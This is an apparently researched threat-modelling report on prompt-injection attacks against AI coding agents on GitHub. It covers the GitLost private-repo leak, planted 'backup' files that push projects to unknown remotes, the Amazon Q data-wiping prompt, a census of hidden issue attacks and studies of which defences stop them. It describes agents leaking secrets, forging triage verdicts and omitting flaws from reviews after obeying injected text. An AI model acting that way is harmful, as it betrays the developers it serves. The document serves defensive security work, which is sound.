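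In July 2026, Sasi Levi of the security company Noma Security showed that an agent in GitHub's Agentic Workflows could leak a file from a private repository. Levi's *GitLost* describes a workflow that started when someone assigned an issue. The agent read the issue's title and body, and it could reply with a comment and read the organization's other repositories, including private ones. The researchers wrote an issue that looked like a request from a sales executive who had just met a customer. After an automation assigned the issue, the agent fetched the README (the file that introduces a project) from a public repository and a private one, then posted both in a public comment.

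Expert Insights' *Researchers Trick Misconfigured GitHub AI Agent Into Leaking a Private Repo* (2026) reports that the model refused a standalone request for private content. It complied once the researchers added a linking word that made the request sound like part of its current task. Agentic Workflows also check an agent's posts before they go out, but those checks presumably found nothing wrong because the workflow allowed comments and ordinary text from a private file doesn't look like a password.

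Noma used its own repositories for the test. Two months later, Cross (2026), in *GitHub Prompt Injection Exposed Private Repos via Issues*, reported no confirmed exploitation. GitLost is good evidence that a workflow with these settings can leak private code, but it doesn't show how many organizations use those settings.

According to GitHub's *Cross-Repository Operations*, an agent's GitHub tools can by default read only the current repository and public ones. If the workflow's author supplies a personal access token or a GitHub App, the tools can read every repository the new credential covers, unless the author also sets a list of permitted ones. Someone who adds a token so that the agent can consult one private library may therefore give it access to forty other repositories by leaving out that list.

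By default, only people with write access or higher can start these workflows, according to Libre-Chip's copy of GitHub's instructions. In Noma's test, an automation started the run, so this restriction didn't keep a stranger's text out of it.

Noma suggested that GitHub add a warning to its documentation about sharing keys between repositories. GitHub hadn't added one when The Next Web's *'GitLost'* appeared in July. In March, GitHub had promised controls that would take account of whether a repository is public or private. It made Agentic Workflows generally available on 28 October, according to Rojas's *GitHub Agentic Workflows open source tool reaches general availability* (2026). InfoQ's *GitHub Makes Agentic Workflows Generally Available with Isolation and Budget Controls* (2026) says the protections still don't cover direct write permissions or custom jobs.

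In SC Media's *'GitLost' prompt injection leaks private repos via GitHub Agentic Workflows*, Levi said that the danger comes from a mismatch between an agent's permissions and the source of its inputs. The most reliable fix is to remove the mismatch. An agent that reads strangers' issues should have no access to private repositories, or it should send its answers somewhere private for an employee to check. InfoQ's *Indirect Prompt Injection Exploits GitHub's AI Agent to Leak Private Repository Data* (2026) reports that Noma's advice includes narrower permissions and limits on what agents can publish.

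An agent running on a developer's laptop can also connect public text to private repositories. In May 2025, BeyondMachines (2025) described an attack that the security company Invariant Labs had demonstrated against developers who connected their own agents to GitHub through MCP. When a developer asked such an agent to look at a public project's issues, the agent read text written by a stranger while it had access to the developer's private repositories.

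Private material can also become public without an attack. The Hacker News' *AI Coding Agents Exposed 13,000 Internal Images, Including Billing Records, on GitHub* (2026) reports that images from more than 300 organizations appeared in public repositories during AI-assisted code reviews.

### Websites that ask for a backup

An agent with a shell can leak private code without posting anything on GitHub. On 5 December 2026, Unit 42, the threat research team at the security company Palo Alto Networks, reported 531 web domains that served an identical file to AI agents. According to Abbi Labs' *531 websites served AI coding agents a "backup" file*, the file sits at an address where agents often look for a plain-text version of a web page. It is presented as instructions for keeping continuous backups. An agent that followed them would add an unfamiliar server as a new remote (another place git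 can send the project) and push every branch and tag to it at the start and end of each session and at several points in between.

The instructions are in plain view and sound responsible. They tell the agent never to commit secrets and to ask the user before changing an existing remote. But they don't require it to ask before adding a new one, so an agent that followed the file exactly could add a remote and send the whole project there. It would then tell the user that the backup had succeeded.

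The server accepts any password, and according to the file, the login doesn't protect what people store there, so others may also be able to read the code. The agent doesn't need write access to the project on GitHub because it pushes the developer's local copy to a different server, where GitHub's roles and branch rules don't apply.

Antipov (2026) points out in *Самый вежливый вор кода* that a push of this kind also sends the project's past versions, including any password that someone once committed and deleted a week later. Uncommitted changes and files that git doesn't track stay on the laptop, so a key in an untracked settings file would be safe from this particular request.

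Unit 42 doesn't know whether any agent obeyed and hasn't connected to the server. There are also fewer attackers than the number of domains suggests. Of the 523 hosts with a recorded address, 521 are in two neighbouring address ranges at one hosting provider, which suggests a single operator or shared software. Most of the sites are parked, newly registered or used for gambling, though 20 are among the million most popular.

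Antipov recommends that agents ask the developer before they add a remote or push. This works only if the developer reads the remote's address, since a request to back up the project sounds sensible. A firewall that permits only known servers would block a push to an unknown one even if the developer approved it.

### Destroying data: the Amazon Q incident

In July 2025, someone slipped an instruction to wipe users' data into Amazon Q Developer, Amazon's AI coding assistant. According to *Security Update for Amazon Q Developer Extension for Visual Studio Code* (2025), from Amazon's cloud business AWS, the build system for the assistant's Visual Studio Code extension had a GitHub token with broader permissions than it needed. The attacker used it to commit malicious code to the extension's public repository, and the release process automatically included that code in version 1.84.0. *Hacker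 Exposes Amazon Q Security Flaws Using Covert Code* (Johnivan, 2025) dates the commit to 13 July and the release to 17 July.

AWSInsider's *Formatting Flaw Foils Attempted Prompt Injection on Amazon Q* (2025) says the attacker submitted pull requests. Both accounts could be right if the attacker used a pull request to get the token, but Amazon's statement doesn't explain how the attacker got it.

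The malicious code was supposed to run when VS Code started the extension and then call Amazon Q's command-line agent, according to Vulners' *CVE-2025-8217 Inert Malicious script injected into Amazon Q Developer Visual Studio Code*. The prompt instructed the agent to clean the system by deleting local files and then storage, servers and user accounts in Amazon's cloud.

Here the attacker already had a way in and wanted to use the agents on other people's computers to do the damage, whereas in most attacks on coding agents so far, the agent was the way into a project. An agent suits this because it can find out what a particular user has and may already hold the credentials to delete it. Filters that remove hidden text from issues wouldn't have helped, because the instruction would have come from the user's own software.

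Amazon found that a syntax error had stopped the code from running. It revoked the token, withdrew the bad version and released a clean one. McLaughlin reports in *AWS Took its Time Disclosing Security Flaw in AI Coding Tool* that Amazon also said no customers lost data. The users were lucky, because Amazon credited only the syntax error with stopping the code. The instruction never reached the agent, so nobody found out whether the agent would have followed it.

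The attacker contacted the news site 404 Media and claimed to be exposing Amazon's "AI security theater", according to BeyondMachines. That claim is consistent with code that was never meant to work, but the code could also have failed because of an ordinary mistake. For a threat model, the motive matters less than the method, because anyone who can change an agent's software can give instructions to every copy of it. Destroying users' data therefore belongs among the possible results of a malicious release.

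Attackers have also tried to destroy data through web pages. In April 2026, researchers at the security company Forcepoint found ten real websites with instructions planted for AI assistants. HackRead's *Hackers Use Hidden Website Instructions in New Attacks on AI Assistants* reports that one site hid a command, aimed at the command-line tools developers use, to delete a backup folder.

An agent that can push could delete branches or overwrite a project's history. Most projects would recover the code, because developers usually have full copies on their own machines, but those copies don't include issues and comments. Cloud data is harder to restore, especially if the credential that can delete a database can also delete its backups. Deleting backups should therefore require a separate credential that no agent can reach.

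### Making the project pay

Each run of an agentic workflow costs money for machine time and for the model provider's charges, according to GitHub's *Cost Management*. If strangers can start the agent by opening an issue, an attacker can spend the project's money with a short script that opens many issues. The model charge also grows with the length of the prompt, so longer issues cost more.

An attacker can run up costs without fooling the model, because the provider charges for the text the model reads even if the agent spots the attack and refuses. Removing the agent's tools makes each run cheaper, since an agent with tools may call the model many times in one run and send a longer record of its work each time. But a review agent without tools still has to read what a stranger submits, and the project still pays for that.

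Three kinds of limit do help, because they stop runs before the model starts or restrict the total:

- **Who can start the agent.** GitHub's *Automated Repository Maintenance* shows how to skip runs according to the author's relationship to the project, before the agent begins. Skipping all unknown authors prevents nearly all of this abuse, but it shuts out first-time bug reporters, as GitHub Next's filter does.
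- **How often each person can start it.** The strictest setting in GitHub's *Rate Limiting Controls* is one run every three hours, or eight a day. An attacker with fifty accounts could still start 400.
- **How much the agent can spend.** An example in GitHub's *Effective Tokens replaced by AI Credits* (2026) sets limits of 100 credits per run and 500 per day. A credit is worth one cent, so the most a project could lose on model charges is about $5 a day.

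The spending limit also lets an attacker shut down the triage agent every morning by opening five long issues. Five runs at the maximum would use up the day's budget, and the agent would presumably stop working for everyone until the next day. Most maintainers would still choose that over an unlimited bill, especially if they can sort issues by hand for a day. A project that requires an agent's review before each merge would have a bigger problem, so it needs a way to continue without the agent.

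A hijacked agent can also waste people's time. GitHub's threat model includes an agent that floods a project with pointless issues and pull requests until the maintainers can't keep up. The limit on an agent's requests applies to each run, so an attacker who can start more runs can have the agent make more requests.

### Whether anyone can undo the harm, and when they would notice

| Harm | Can anyone undo it? | Who bears it | When someone would notice |
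|---|---|---|---|
| Private code posted in public | No, because deleting the comment doesn't delete copies | The code's owner, and people whose data it contains | When a member reads the thread |
| Project history sent to an unknown server | No | The same people | Possibly never, unless someone checks the remotes or network records |
| Code deleted from a repository | Usually, from a developer's copy | The developers, who lose time | Usually within hours on an active project |
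| Cloud data deleted | Only from a backup the agent couldn't reach | The account's owner and its customers | When a service fails |
| Backups deleted | Rarely | The same people | When someone needs to restore something |
| Model charges | Only if the provider refunds them | Whoever pays for the model | At a spending limit, or when the bill comes |

After a leak of private code, the owner can at least make the stolen secrets useless by replacing them. If a project has the unfamiliar backup remote, Antipov advises replacing every secret ever committed to the project. An old project can have many, which is a good reason to search the history for secrets before a leak.

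A cost attack can be hard to tell from normal use. GitHub warns that workflows running on every pull request can build up large bills unnoticed, even without an attacker. A few extra issues a day from new accounts might look like growing interest in the project. An alert on the cost per account would reveal an attacker using a single account sooner than the monthly total would, but not an attacker who spreads the work across many accounts.

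For the triage agent in a public project, the threat model should include theft of private code only if the agent can access private material. If strangers can start the agent, they can run up costs even when it can only choose a label, so the threat model should include that too.

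## How often each goal is attempted and how often it succeeds

A threat model that lists stolen tokens, malicious releases, false reviews and inflated bills also needs to include how likely each one is. Studies from 2026 allow better estimates than "low" or "high", as long as three things are estimated separately: how often someone pursues a goal (attempts), whether an outsider's text can reach the agent and lead to that outcome (exposure), and how often an attack works once it reaches an exposed agent (success). A maintainer can check exposure directly and test success, but usually has to estimate attempts from other projects' data.

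### Attempts: a census of hidden text

The best evidence on attempts is a census that Nakibly and Babo published in November 2026. They searched 142.7 million public issues, pull requests and comments on GitHub for instructions to AI agents that human readers can't see. These included every public issue and pull request from June to September 2026, about 95 million in total. The rest came from GH Archive, an incomplete public record of GitHub activity, and went back to August 2025.

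The researchers looked in HTML comments, which GitHub doesn't display but most agents receive. Searching for suspicious phrases had produced mostly false alarms (116 of 123 matches in one month of data), many of them from people discussing or testing for prompt injection. About 4.9 million items contained hidden text. A fast model picked out 34,448 that might address an agent, and a stronger model kept 13,141. More than half of those contained only text from the project's own templates, which GitHub copies into new issues and pull requests. Reviewers read the remaining 5,251 by hand and found 2,281 that did address AI agents, mostly notes from projects to their own agents, and only 43 attacks.

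In the manual review, only 32 of the 1,019 items that the stronger model had labelled as attacks turned out to be attacks. The model had put the other 11 real attacks in a different category.

An attack here means text that tries to make someone else's agent act against their interests. The table sorts the 43 attacks by goal. The last column shows results from a later test, in which only one of five models followed any of the attacks.

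| Goal | Attacks | Aimed at six large vendors | Followed by the one model that complied |
|---|---|---|---|
| Steal secrets | 19 | 11 | 4 |
| Get the agent to do a side task | 16 | 0 | 0 |
| Forge the agent's verdict | 8 | 8 | 4 |

The vendors are Microsoft, Google, OpenAI, Anthropic, GitHub and Elastic, which together received 44% of the attacks. These attacks include all eight attempts to forge a verdict, each aimed at a triage agent. In one, the attacker told Microsoft's triage agent that an issue had already passed a check and had to be let through. None of the eight was an attempt to get a code review agent to approve a change, so the census provides little evidence of how often attackers try that.

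A single account posted 11 of the 16 side tasks, so the total makes them look more common than they are. Those 11 were the bait issues that asked agents for GitHub stars. One of the other five would count as malicious code in most threat models. A user of a small chat bot requested a new command, and hidden text told the coding agent to make the command secretly award that user a million points.

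Nine of the 43 attacks named the agent's real tools or output fields, which appear only in the project's workflow files, so those attackers had clearly prepared. Several attacks also show signs of security research. Six sent data to services that researchers often use to prove that an attack ran, and several targeted projects that pay for bug reports. The accounts that still exist had a median age of 2.8 years, so most were not throwaway accounts. But a criminal can use the same services and an old account, and the census had already excluded 11 harmless, openly declared tests, so a maintainer can't assume that the remaining attacks were harmless.

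The count is a minimum because it leaves out visible instructions, private repositories, commit messages and configuration files. The account suspected of attacking Cline put its instructions in a visible issue title, which the census would not have counted. Comments are also poorly covered because they came only from GH Archive, which in August 2026 held about 2% of the issues in the complete collection.

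The census also covered READMEs, which a project's maintainers write and visitors' agents read. Four of the two million most-starred repositories contained an attack, but there were only two distinct attacks, each found in two copies of a project. One was an instruction for agents to buy a particular digital token. A search of 250,000 new repositories found no attacks. This is some reassurance for developers who open unfamiliar projects, though malicious code in a project can do harm without a hidden message to the agent.

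### Replaying the attacks

Nakibly and Babo tested all 43 attacks on five models, with each model acting as the kind of agent the attacker had targeted. The tools were mock versions that recorded the model's calls without carrying them out. They also ran each test with the hidden text removed, to tell which actions the text caused and which were part of the model's ordinary work.

GPT-5.6 Luna, the smallest and fastest of the five models, fully or partly carried out eight attacks (19%). GPT-5.6 Terra and three Claude 5.5 models carried out none. Removing HTML comments stopped all eight attacks, seven of which involved triage agents. A small model is a natural choice for triage because the job runs on every new issue.

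Luna followed half of the forged verdicts and about a fifth of the attempts to steal secrets. Models may resist secret theft better than forged verdicts, but there were too few attempts to be sure. The 95% intervals overlap widely, at roughly 22–78% for forged verdicts and 9–43% for theft.

Claude Opus gave no answer to 22 of the 43 items, and Claude Sonnet gave none to 16. Not answering blocks the attack, but it also leaves the issue unsorted. Each model got one try at each item and one response per try, with a prompt that only approximated the real project's. The results show that some of these attacks could work, but they don't give a success rate for any live project.

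### Exposure: which workflows let outsiders in

Wang, Hou and colleagues (2026), in *Demystifying and Detecting Agentic Workflow Injection Vulnerabilities in GitHub Actions*, measured exposure in 13,392 workflows that use AI, from 10,792 repositories. Their program traced where text from outsiders could go in each workflow file and looked for two weaknesses. In the first, the text enters the prompt of an agent that has tools. In the second, a model turns the text into an output, such as a summary or a list of labels, and an ordinary script acts on that output. The second weakness doesn't require an agent, since a model that only summarizes issues can cause harm if a script puts its summary into a command.

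The program found 881 workflows with such a path. Of these, 362 effectively blocked outsiders, usually by limiting who could start the AI step. The researchers checked the other 519 by hand and judged 496 exploitable, across 440 repositories. Those 496 were 3.7% of all the workflows in the study. Fendley and colleagues' larger search, which attacked private copies of projects, also found about 3.7%, but the two studies used different samples and tests, so the match may be a coincidence.

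Outsiders could get in through issue titles and descriptions in 429 of the 496 cases. They could influence changes on GitHub, such as labels and comments, in 391 cases, and shell commands or other tools in 307. These categories overlap, and they describe attackers' capabilities rather than their goals.

The average hides a very large difference between the components that projects use to add AI to a workflow:

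| Component | Workflows using it | Exploitable | Share |
|---|---|---|---|
| GitHub's AI inference action | 795 | 393 | 49% |
| Google's Gemini CLI action | 244 | 31 | 13% |
| Anthropic's Claude Code base action | 227 | 20 | 9% |
| OpenAI's Codex action | 492 | 14 | 3% |
| Anthropic's Claude Code action | 5,212 | 13 | 0.2% |

The last two have built-in controls on who can start them, but the first three had none when Wang and colleagues examined them. Only 21 of the 1,033 AI components in the study had such controls. GitHub's AI inference action returns text rather than acting as an agent, and nearly all the problems come from the scripts that use its output. Seven of the 26 workflows whose maintainers responded to a report were named "summary.yml", which suggests that people were copying an example. To assess its exposure, a project should therefore first check which component it uses and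 whether anyone has loosened the default settings.

The researchers confirmed these weaknesses by reading the workflows, without attacking them. Some of the workflows may never run, since 156 of the 343 previously unreported weaknesses were in repositories with no stars and no record of a successful run. The program also missed 13 real weaknesses that turned up in a check of 400 warnings from other scanners, and it apparently didn't trace configuration files from pull requests. The study is from May. By September, a GitHub search by Isbarov and colleagues found about 30,300 workflow files that mentioned the Claude Code action, nearly six times as many as the May study had collected, though the two searches may not be comparable.

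### Success in live workflows

GitInject, built by Isbarov and colleagues, tests whether attacks work on GitHub itself. It creates a temporary repository, submits a malicious issue or pull request, lets the real workflow run, and checks the result, for example whether a token has appeared in a comment. The researchers tried eleven kinds of attack on five workflows that used agents from Anthropic, OpenAI, Google and Cline. Not every attack applied to every workflow, so there were 23 combinations.

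| Goal | Combinations that worked with at least one model |
|---|---|
| Steal credentials | 5 of 10 |
| Make a review miss a flaw | 5 of 6 |
| List the owner's private repositories | 1 of 3 |
| Run up costs | 4 of 4 |

These fractions show which goals are harder to prevent, but they aren't probabilities, because a combination counts as a success even if two of the three models tested on it refused every time. The cost attack used a very long pull request description and always worked. A refusal cost about $0.32 and a compliant run $1.11, so a hundred such pull requests would cost between $32 and $111.

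In the review attack, a pull request added a security check that took slightly different amounts of time for different wrong guesses, a subtle flaw that can help an attacker work out a secret value. The same pull request included a configuration file with a note to the reviewer that a separate team handled that kind of comparison. Claude followed the note and reported only other problems, but it found the flaw when the file was absent.

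Success depended heavily on the model and on where the attacker put the instructions:

| Model | Attacks in pull request or issue text | Attacks in a configuration file |
|---|---|---|
| Claude Sonnet 4.5 | 0 of 4 | 2 of 2 |
| Claude Haiku 4.5 | 0 of 4 | 2 of 2 |
| Claude Opus 4.7 | 0 of 4 | 0 of 2 |
| GPT-4o mini | 2 of 2 | 2 of 2 |
| GPT-5 | 0 of 2 | 2 of 2 |
| GPT-5.4 | 0 of 2 | 0 of 2 |
| Gemini 2.5 Flash | 1 of 4 | 2 of 2 |
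| Gemini 3 Flash | 1 of 4 | 2 of 2 |
| Gemini 3.1 Pro | 0 of 4 | 2 of 2 |

The table leaves out the cost attack and the tests on Cline. Six of the nine models resisted all attack instructions in pull request and issue text, but seven of the nine followed those in configuration files. Newer models from Anthropic and OpenAI resisted both, while the newest Gemini model in the test did not. All nine models are now old, so the table is stronger evidence that the two routes need separate estimates than of how any current model behaves.

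The gap between the routes persisted when the wording changed. The researchers had a model write ten new versions of the theft and review attacks for each route, and Claude Sonnet 4.5 obeyed all of them in a configuration file and none in a pull request description. The same gap appeared on GitLab, another code-hosting site, but mostly disappeared on Hugging Face, where an attempt to steal a token through the pull request description worked in all five runs. A success rate from one platform may therefore not hold on another.

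### What five runs can show

The researchers ran each combination five times, and on GitHub the five runs always had the same outcome. With so few runs, the true success rate could still be as high as 43.4% where all five failed, or as low as 56.6% where all five succeeded.

An attack that usually fails can still be a threat, because attackers can try again. If an attack works one time in ten and each attempt is independent, a tester who runs it five times has a 59% chance of seeing only failures, and may well record the attack as harmless. An attacker who opens twenty issues has an 88% chance of succeeding at least once. The threat model should therefore list a test result of "0 of 5" as "probably below half", and testers should do more runs for any goal that would do serious harm.

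### What simulators missed

Live tests are slow, so a team might prefer a simulator in which the agent uses imitation tools. Isbarov and colleagues compared three well-known simulators with their own live results on 69 attack tests, 14 of which had succeeded in the live tests. AgentDojo predicted four of those 14 successes, and InjecAgent and ToolEmu predicted none.

The simulators did not reproduce the contents of a real runner, such as the job token saved at checkout. When a model obeys an instruction to read that token, the simulated shell finds nothing and the simulator records a failure, but the same attack succeeds on GitHub. InjecAgent and ToolEmu predicted that every attack would fail. Because most did, their predictions matched the live results 79.7% of the time, more often than AgentDojo's, so accuracy alone is a poor way to compare the simulators.

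Simulators can also raise false alarms. AgentDojo predicted success for eight attacks that GitHub's restrictions blocked. Even a live test can mislead if it runs from the wrong account. Claude suggested hiding commands in a failing test's error message, which a second workflow would pass to an agent. The agent moved a release label to unreviewed code in all five runs when the repository's owner submitted the change, but the second workflow's agent job never ran when an outsider submitted it from a fork. Tests should therefore use an account with only the permissions the attacker would have.

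### Which defences stop which goals

Isbarov and colleagues tested defences against manipulated reviews and a cost attack, as well as the credential thefts discussed earlier. The table groups the nine attacks by goal and shows how many still worked. The last column shows how many of five ordinary review tasks the agent could still do.

| Defence | Credential theft (of 4) | Manipulated review (of 4) | Cost attack (of 1) | Ordinary tasks (of 5) |
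|---|---|---|---|---|
| None | 4 | 4 | 1 | 5 |
| Don't save the job token at checkout | 1 | 4 | 1 | 5 |
| Restrict the agent's shell commands | 0 | 4 | 1 | 4 |
| Delete Markdown files before the review | 1 | 1 | 1 | 4 |
| The three defences above together | 0 | 1 | 1 | 4 |
| Let the agent advise but not merge | 4 | 4 | 1 | 4 |
| Accept only trusted authors | 0 | 0 | 0 | 4 |
| The first three plus trusted authors | 0 | 0 | 0 | 3 |

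Saving no token and restricting the shell would have stopped every theft in the test, but all four manipulated reviews would still have worked, because a reviewer doesn't need a secret or a shell to leave a flaw out of its report. A team that took only those two precautions might reasonably, but wrongly, think it had dealt with prompt injection.

Deleting Markdown files stopped three of the four manipulated reviews because the instructions for those three were in CLAUDE.md or a similar file. The fourth review's instructions were in the pull request's description. This defence also hides legitimate changes to documentation, and attackers may be able to use other file types. Gemini CLI loads custom commands from a different file type, and Anthropic's action can load custom tools written in Python and TypeScript, but the researchers didn't test either.

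The row for an agent that only advises overstates the risk of a malicious merge because it counts misled reviews. By that measure, restricting the agent to advice achieves nothing, but a false approval from an agent that can't merge still has to get past a person. The likelihood of a goal depends on which outcome counts as success, so the threat model should specify whether its estimate is for a misleading comment or a bad change on the main branch.

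The trusted-author filter stopped every attack in the test because each came from someone not on the list. It would not protect against a malicious file that somebody had already merged.

### Poisoned projects

Two studies from August 2026 examine what happens when a developer runs an agent in a project that an attacker has changed. They show how much the success rate for one goal can vary, but neither can show which goals succeed most often, because each tests only one.

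In *Beyond the Payload*, Zhu, Zhao and colleagues (2026) took 20 real projects and planted code in them that would send a system file to a server. They then ran Codex with GPT-5.4 on ordinary tasks in these projects 1,920 times. The planted code sent the file in 45.5% of runs (interval 41.1–50.0%) when the task was to run the tests, 24.9% when it was to set up the project, 14.8% when it was to add a feature and 8.6% when it was to fix a bug. Running the tests also ran the attacker's code, so the attacker rarely had to persuade the agent of anything. When asked to run the tests, Codex warned the user in only 9.4% of runs, compared with 34.9% when asked to set up the project.

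Security rules in the agent's instructions made warnings somewhat more common but barely changed the number of thefts, partly because some warnings came after the code had run. In the same study, Claude Code with Sonnet 4.6 leaked the file in only 6.6% of 610 runs, but Zhu and colleagues recorded no completed tasks in those runs. Either it stopped before reaching the planted code or the scoring went wrong, so the low figure is weak evidence that it resists attacks.

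*Workspace Topology as an Attack Vector in Agentic Coding Assistants* calculates an attack's success rate by multiplying the share of sessions in which the agent opens the malicious file by the share of those in which it then obeys the instructions inside. The test used an older open-weight model, gpt-oss-120b, and a README that told the agent to run a planted script. In the simplest projects, the agent opened the file in 92.1% of sessions and obeyed in 47.6% of those, for an overall rate of 44.0%. In the most complex projects, the overall rate was 26.5%, mostly because the agent obeyed less often. When the instructions were in source code four folders deep, the rate fell to 8.5%, largely because the agent seldom opened the file.

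A filter or an author check lowers the chance that the agent sees the text, while a better model lowers the chance that the agent obeys it. When the harness loads a configuration file automatically, the chance that the agent sees it is 100%, so the only useful defence is to make the agent less likely to obey it.

### A likelihood for one project

It is best to start with exposure, because it can rule out a goal entirely. If the agent can't reach any secrets, the chance of stealing one through it is zero. For each remaining goal, the maintainer needs to estimate how many attempts will reach the agent per year, *n*, and the chance that each succeeds, *s*. If the attempts are independent, the chance of at least one success in a year is 1 − (1 − *s*)ⁿ.

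Ideally, *s* comes from running attacks on a private copy of the project's own workflow, with its current model and fake secrets. Failing that, the published results give a starting point:

| Goal | Attempts in the census | What decides exposure | Evidence on success |
|---|---|---|---|
| Steal credentials | 19 | Which secrets the agent can reach, and where it can write | One of five models tried 4 of 19 |
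| Forge a triage decision | 8 | Whether anything acts on the decision without a human check | The same model followed 4 of 8 |
| Make a review miss a flaw | None found in hidden text | Whether outsiders' configuration files load, and who merges | 5 of 6 combinations worked in GitInject |
| Run up costs | Not measurable this way | Who can start the agent, and the spending limit | 4 of 4 combinations worked |

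None of these studies gives a success rate for publishing a malicious release or deleting data. For those goals, the maintainer has to estimate the likelihood of each step separately, such as stealing a publish token and then using it.

To estimate *n*, the project needs a suitable comparison group. Google's Gemini CLI project received two hidden attempts to steal secrets from its triage agent in the four months the census fully covered, or about six a year. Suppose an equally prominent project runs its triage agent on a model as easy to fool as Luna, which tried to carry out 21% of such attacks. The chance that the agent tries to carry out at least one in a year is 76%. Uncertainty in Luna's rate alone gives a range of 41–97%. A model that resisted all 19 attacks could still have a true rate of up to 17%, so the yearly chance could be anywhere from near zero to 67%.

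Those figures are for the agent trying to leak a secret. The attacker is less likely to receive it, because a filter or a missing permission may block the leak. The figures also cover only hidden text, so the number of attempts is probably too low.

An ordinary project faces far fewer attempts. Excluding the six vendors and the bait issues, the census found six attacks in those four months, or 18 a year. Isbarov and colleagues found about 34,000 workflow files that used the main Claude, Codex and Gemini actions, which gives roughly one hidden attack a year for every 1,900 files. This estimate is very rough, since a project may have several such files, many of the files don't accept outsiders' text, and some targets may have used other tools. Even if the real rate is ten times higher, most small projects would see no such attack this year.

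Entering ranges like these in the threat model, with a note on where each came from, is more honest than entering single numbers. A range of "1 in 200 to 1 in 2,000 a year" is precise enough to distinguish a goal from one that is more likely than not.

### Why rare attempts don't mean low risk

The census found one attack for every 3.3 million issues and comments, but this average understates the risk to the projects attackers target. Most of those issues and comments are in projects that have no agent, or none that outsiders can influence. Gemini CLI received four of the 43 attacks and Microsoft's agent framework received three. A project that adopts a triage agent and becomes well known joins the group that attackers target, perhaps without any change to its workflow.

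A single success can also affect many users. In the Cline case, one issue title probably led to a token that could be used to publish to everyone who installed the package. An attempt takes almost no effort, and once a working method is public, others can copy it within days, so last year's count is a poor guide to how many attacks will occur in the week after a method is published.

When Nakibly and Babo checked on 10 November, 34 of the 43 attacks still had their hidden text. The account behind the bait issues had removed seven of the others, and only one of the targeted projects had deleted an attack. Several maintainers had closed the issue, which doesn't remove its text. A new agent that works through a project's old issues may therefore read an attack that someone wrote months earlier for a different agent.

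## How credential lifetime changes what a theft is worth

A hidden instruction can sit in an old issue for months before an agent follows it. If the agent then leaks a job token, the token stops working when the job ends, but a publish token leaked in the same comment might work for weeks. The two thefts are equally likely, so a threat model that considered only likelihood would rank them together, even though the attacker has only a few minutes to use the job token and plenty of time to plan how to use the publish token.

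### The usable window

The usable window is the time a thief has to use a stolen credential. It starts when the thief first has a chance to use it, and it ends when the credential expires or someone revokes it, whichever comes first:

usable window = max(0, min(expiry, revocation) − first possible use)

The zero covers thieves who arrive too late. They have no window at all, not a negative one.

Suppose a triage job runs for six minutes, and two minutes in, an attacker gets the agent to leak its job token. An attacker who can use the token immediately has four minutes before it expires at the end of the job. Nobody is likely to notice the leak and revoke the token in that time.

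Suppose an attacker steals a 90-day publish token on day 10, and the maintainers revoke it on day 14. The attacker's window is min(90, 14) − 10 = 4 days. If nobody had noticed the theft, it would have been 80 days. Revocation helped more here than a 30-day lifetime alone, which would have given the attacker 20 days. But revocation works only if the maintainers revoke the right token, which Cline failed to do.

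An attacker who steers the agent may also be able to extend the job token's four minutes by keeping the job running, for example by giving it slow extra work. GitHub lets jobs on its own runners continue for six hours, so the thief could have almost that long to use the token. On a self-hosted runner, which is a machine the project supplies, a job can run for five days, though its token lasts at most 24 hours. A time limit in the workflow file prevents most of this extension. With a ten-minute limit, the thief in the example would have at most eight minutes.

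### Why the attacker's delay matters

In both examples, the attacker can use the credential immediately. The next table adds a delay between the theft and the attacker's first chance to use it.

| Attacker's delay | Window for the job token | Window for the publish token |
|---|---|---|
| 5 seconds | 3 minutes 55 seconds | Almost 4 days |
| 1 minute | 3 minutes | Almost 4 days |
| 5 minutes | None | Almost 4 days |
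| 8 hours | None | 3 days 16 hours |
| 2 days | None | 2 days |
| 5 days | None | None |

An attacker who waits about an hour to use a stolen job token will find it worthless, but the same delay barely reduces the value of a stolen publish token.

If a stolen token stays usable for four minutes, an attacker who looks for stolen tokens once an hour would have only about a 7% chance (4 minutes in 60) of catching it before it expires. A script that watches for leaked tokens and uses them within seconds would catch nearly all of them. A short lifetime is therefore a good defence against people who handle stolen credentials by hand, but a much weaker one against programs. Even the slow attacker could compensate by stealing more tokens, since ten thefts from separate runs would give about a 50% chance of catching at least one in time.

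Some malware already tests stolen credentials automatically. GitGuardian's *Four credential harvesting campaigns hit open source ecosystems in two weeks* describes TrapDoor, a May 2026 campaign that spread through malicious packages. Its npm packages tested the credentials they stole by connecting to AWS and GitHub, so the attackers could learn at once which ones worked.

### What the window is worth

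Doubling the time a stolen credential works does not always double its value to the thief. If publishing a malicious release takes one minute, an attacker can do it with a token that works for either four minutes or four days. The extra time lets the attacker find out what the token can do, wait for a weekend, or sell it to someone else. A model API key is different because the thief benefits from using it continuously, so the owner's loss keeps growing until the key stops working or the account reaches a spending limit.

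A credential's scope matters as much as its lifetime. Two thefts from the hackerbot-claw campaign in early 2026 had very different results. *Campaign Concluded* (Cohen, 2026) reports that the attacker stole a job token with write access from awesome-go, a popular list of Go software. It lists the theft as a confirmed outcome but doesn't list any later use of the token. The attacker may not have tried to use it, or may have tried too late.

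The same attacker did far more damage with the personal access token stolen from Trivy. According to Pillar Security, the attacker pushed two commits directly to the main branch, made the repository private, deleted 97 releases and published a malicious extension, all in under 45 minutes. An eight-hour token with the same scope would have allowed all of this.

Revoking the Trivy token could not undo these effects. The project permanently lost about 32,000 stars, because GitHub deletes them when a repository becomes private. Copied code can be a more serious loss than stars. In a separate attack, a poisoned code editor extension stole credentials from a GitHub employee's machine, and the attackers used them to copy about 3,800 of GitHub's internal repositories, according to Sophos' *GitHub internal repositories breached*. GitHub rotated the credentials afterwards, but the attackers still had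 the code.

An attacker can also use brief access to create a credential that lasts longer. On 29 October 2026, Cursor's *Security notice* reported that a fake Claude Code extension in the Cursor editor's marketplace had affected at most 5,000 users. OpenSourceMalware's *Trojanized Claude Code Extension Plants an SSH Backdoor* (2026) found that the extension added the attacker's SSH key to the user's machine. That key doesn't expire when the victim's own tokens do, and uninstalling the extension wouldn't necessarily remove it.

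For each theft, a threat model can record how long the credential works and how long the damage lasts. The attacker who stole the Trivy token needed less than an hour, but some of the damage was permanent.

### How long common credentials last

Lifetimes range from minutes to forever, even among credentials from the same issuer.

| Credential | How long it lasts | What an attacker needs to get another |
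|---|---|---|
| GitHub job token | Until the job ends, up to 6 hours on GitHub's runners or 24 on self-hosted ones | Control of another job |
| GitHub App installation token | 1 hour | The app's private key |
| GitHub App user token | 8 hours by default | The refresh token |
| Fine-grained personal access token | Up to 1 year, or no expiry | Control of the owner's account |
| Classic personal access token | No expiry unless the owner sets one | Control of the owner's account |
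| npm publish token | Up to 90 days | Control of the owner's account |
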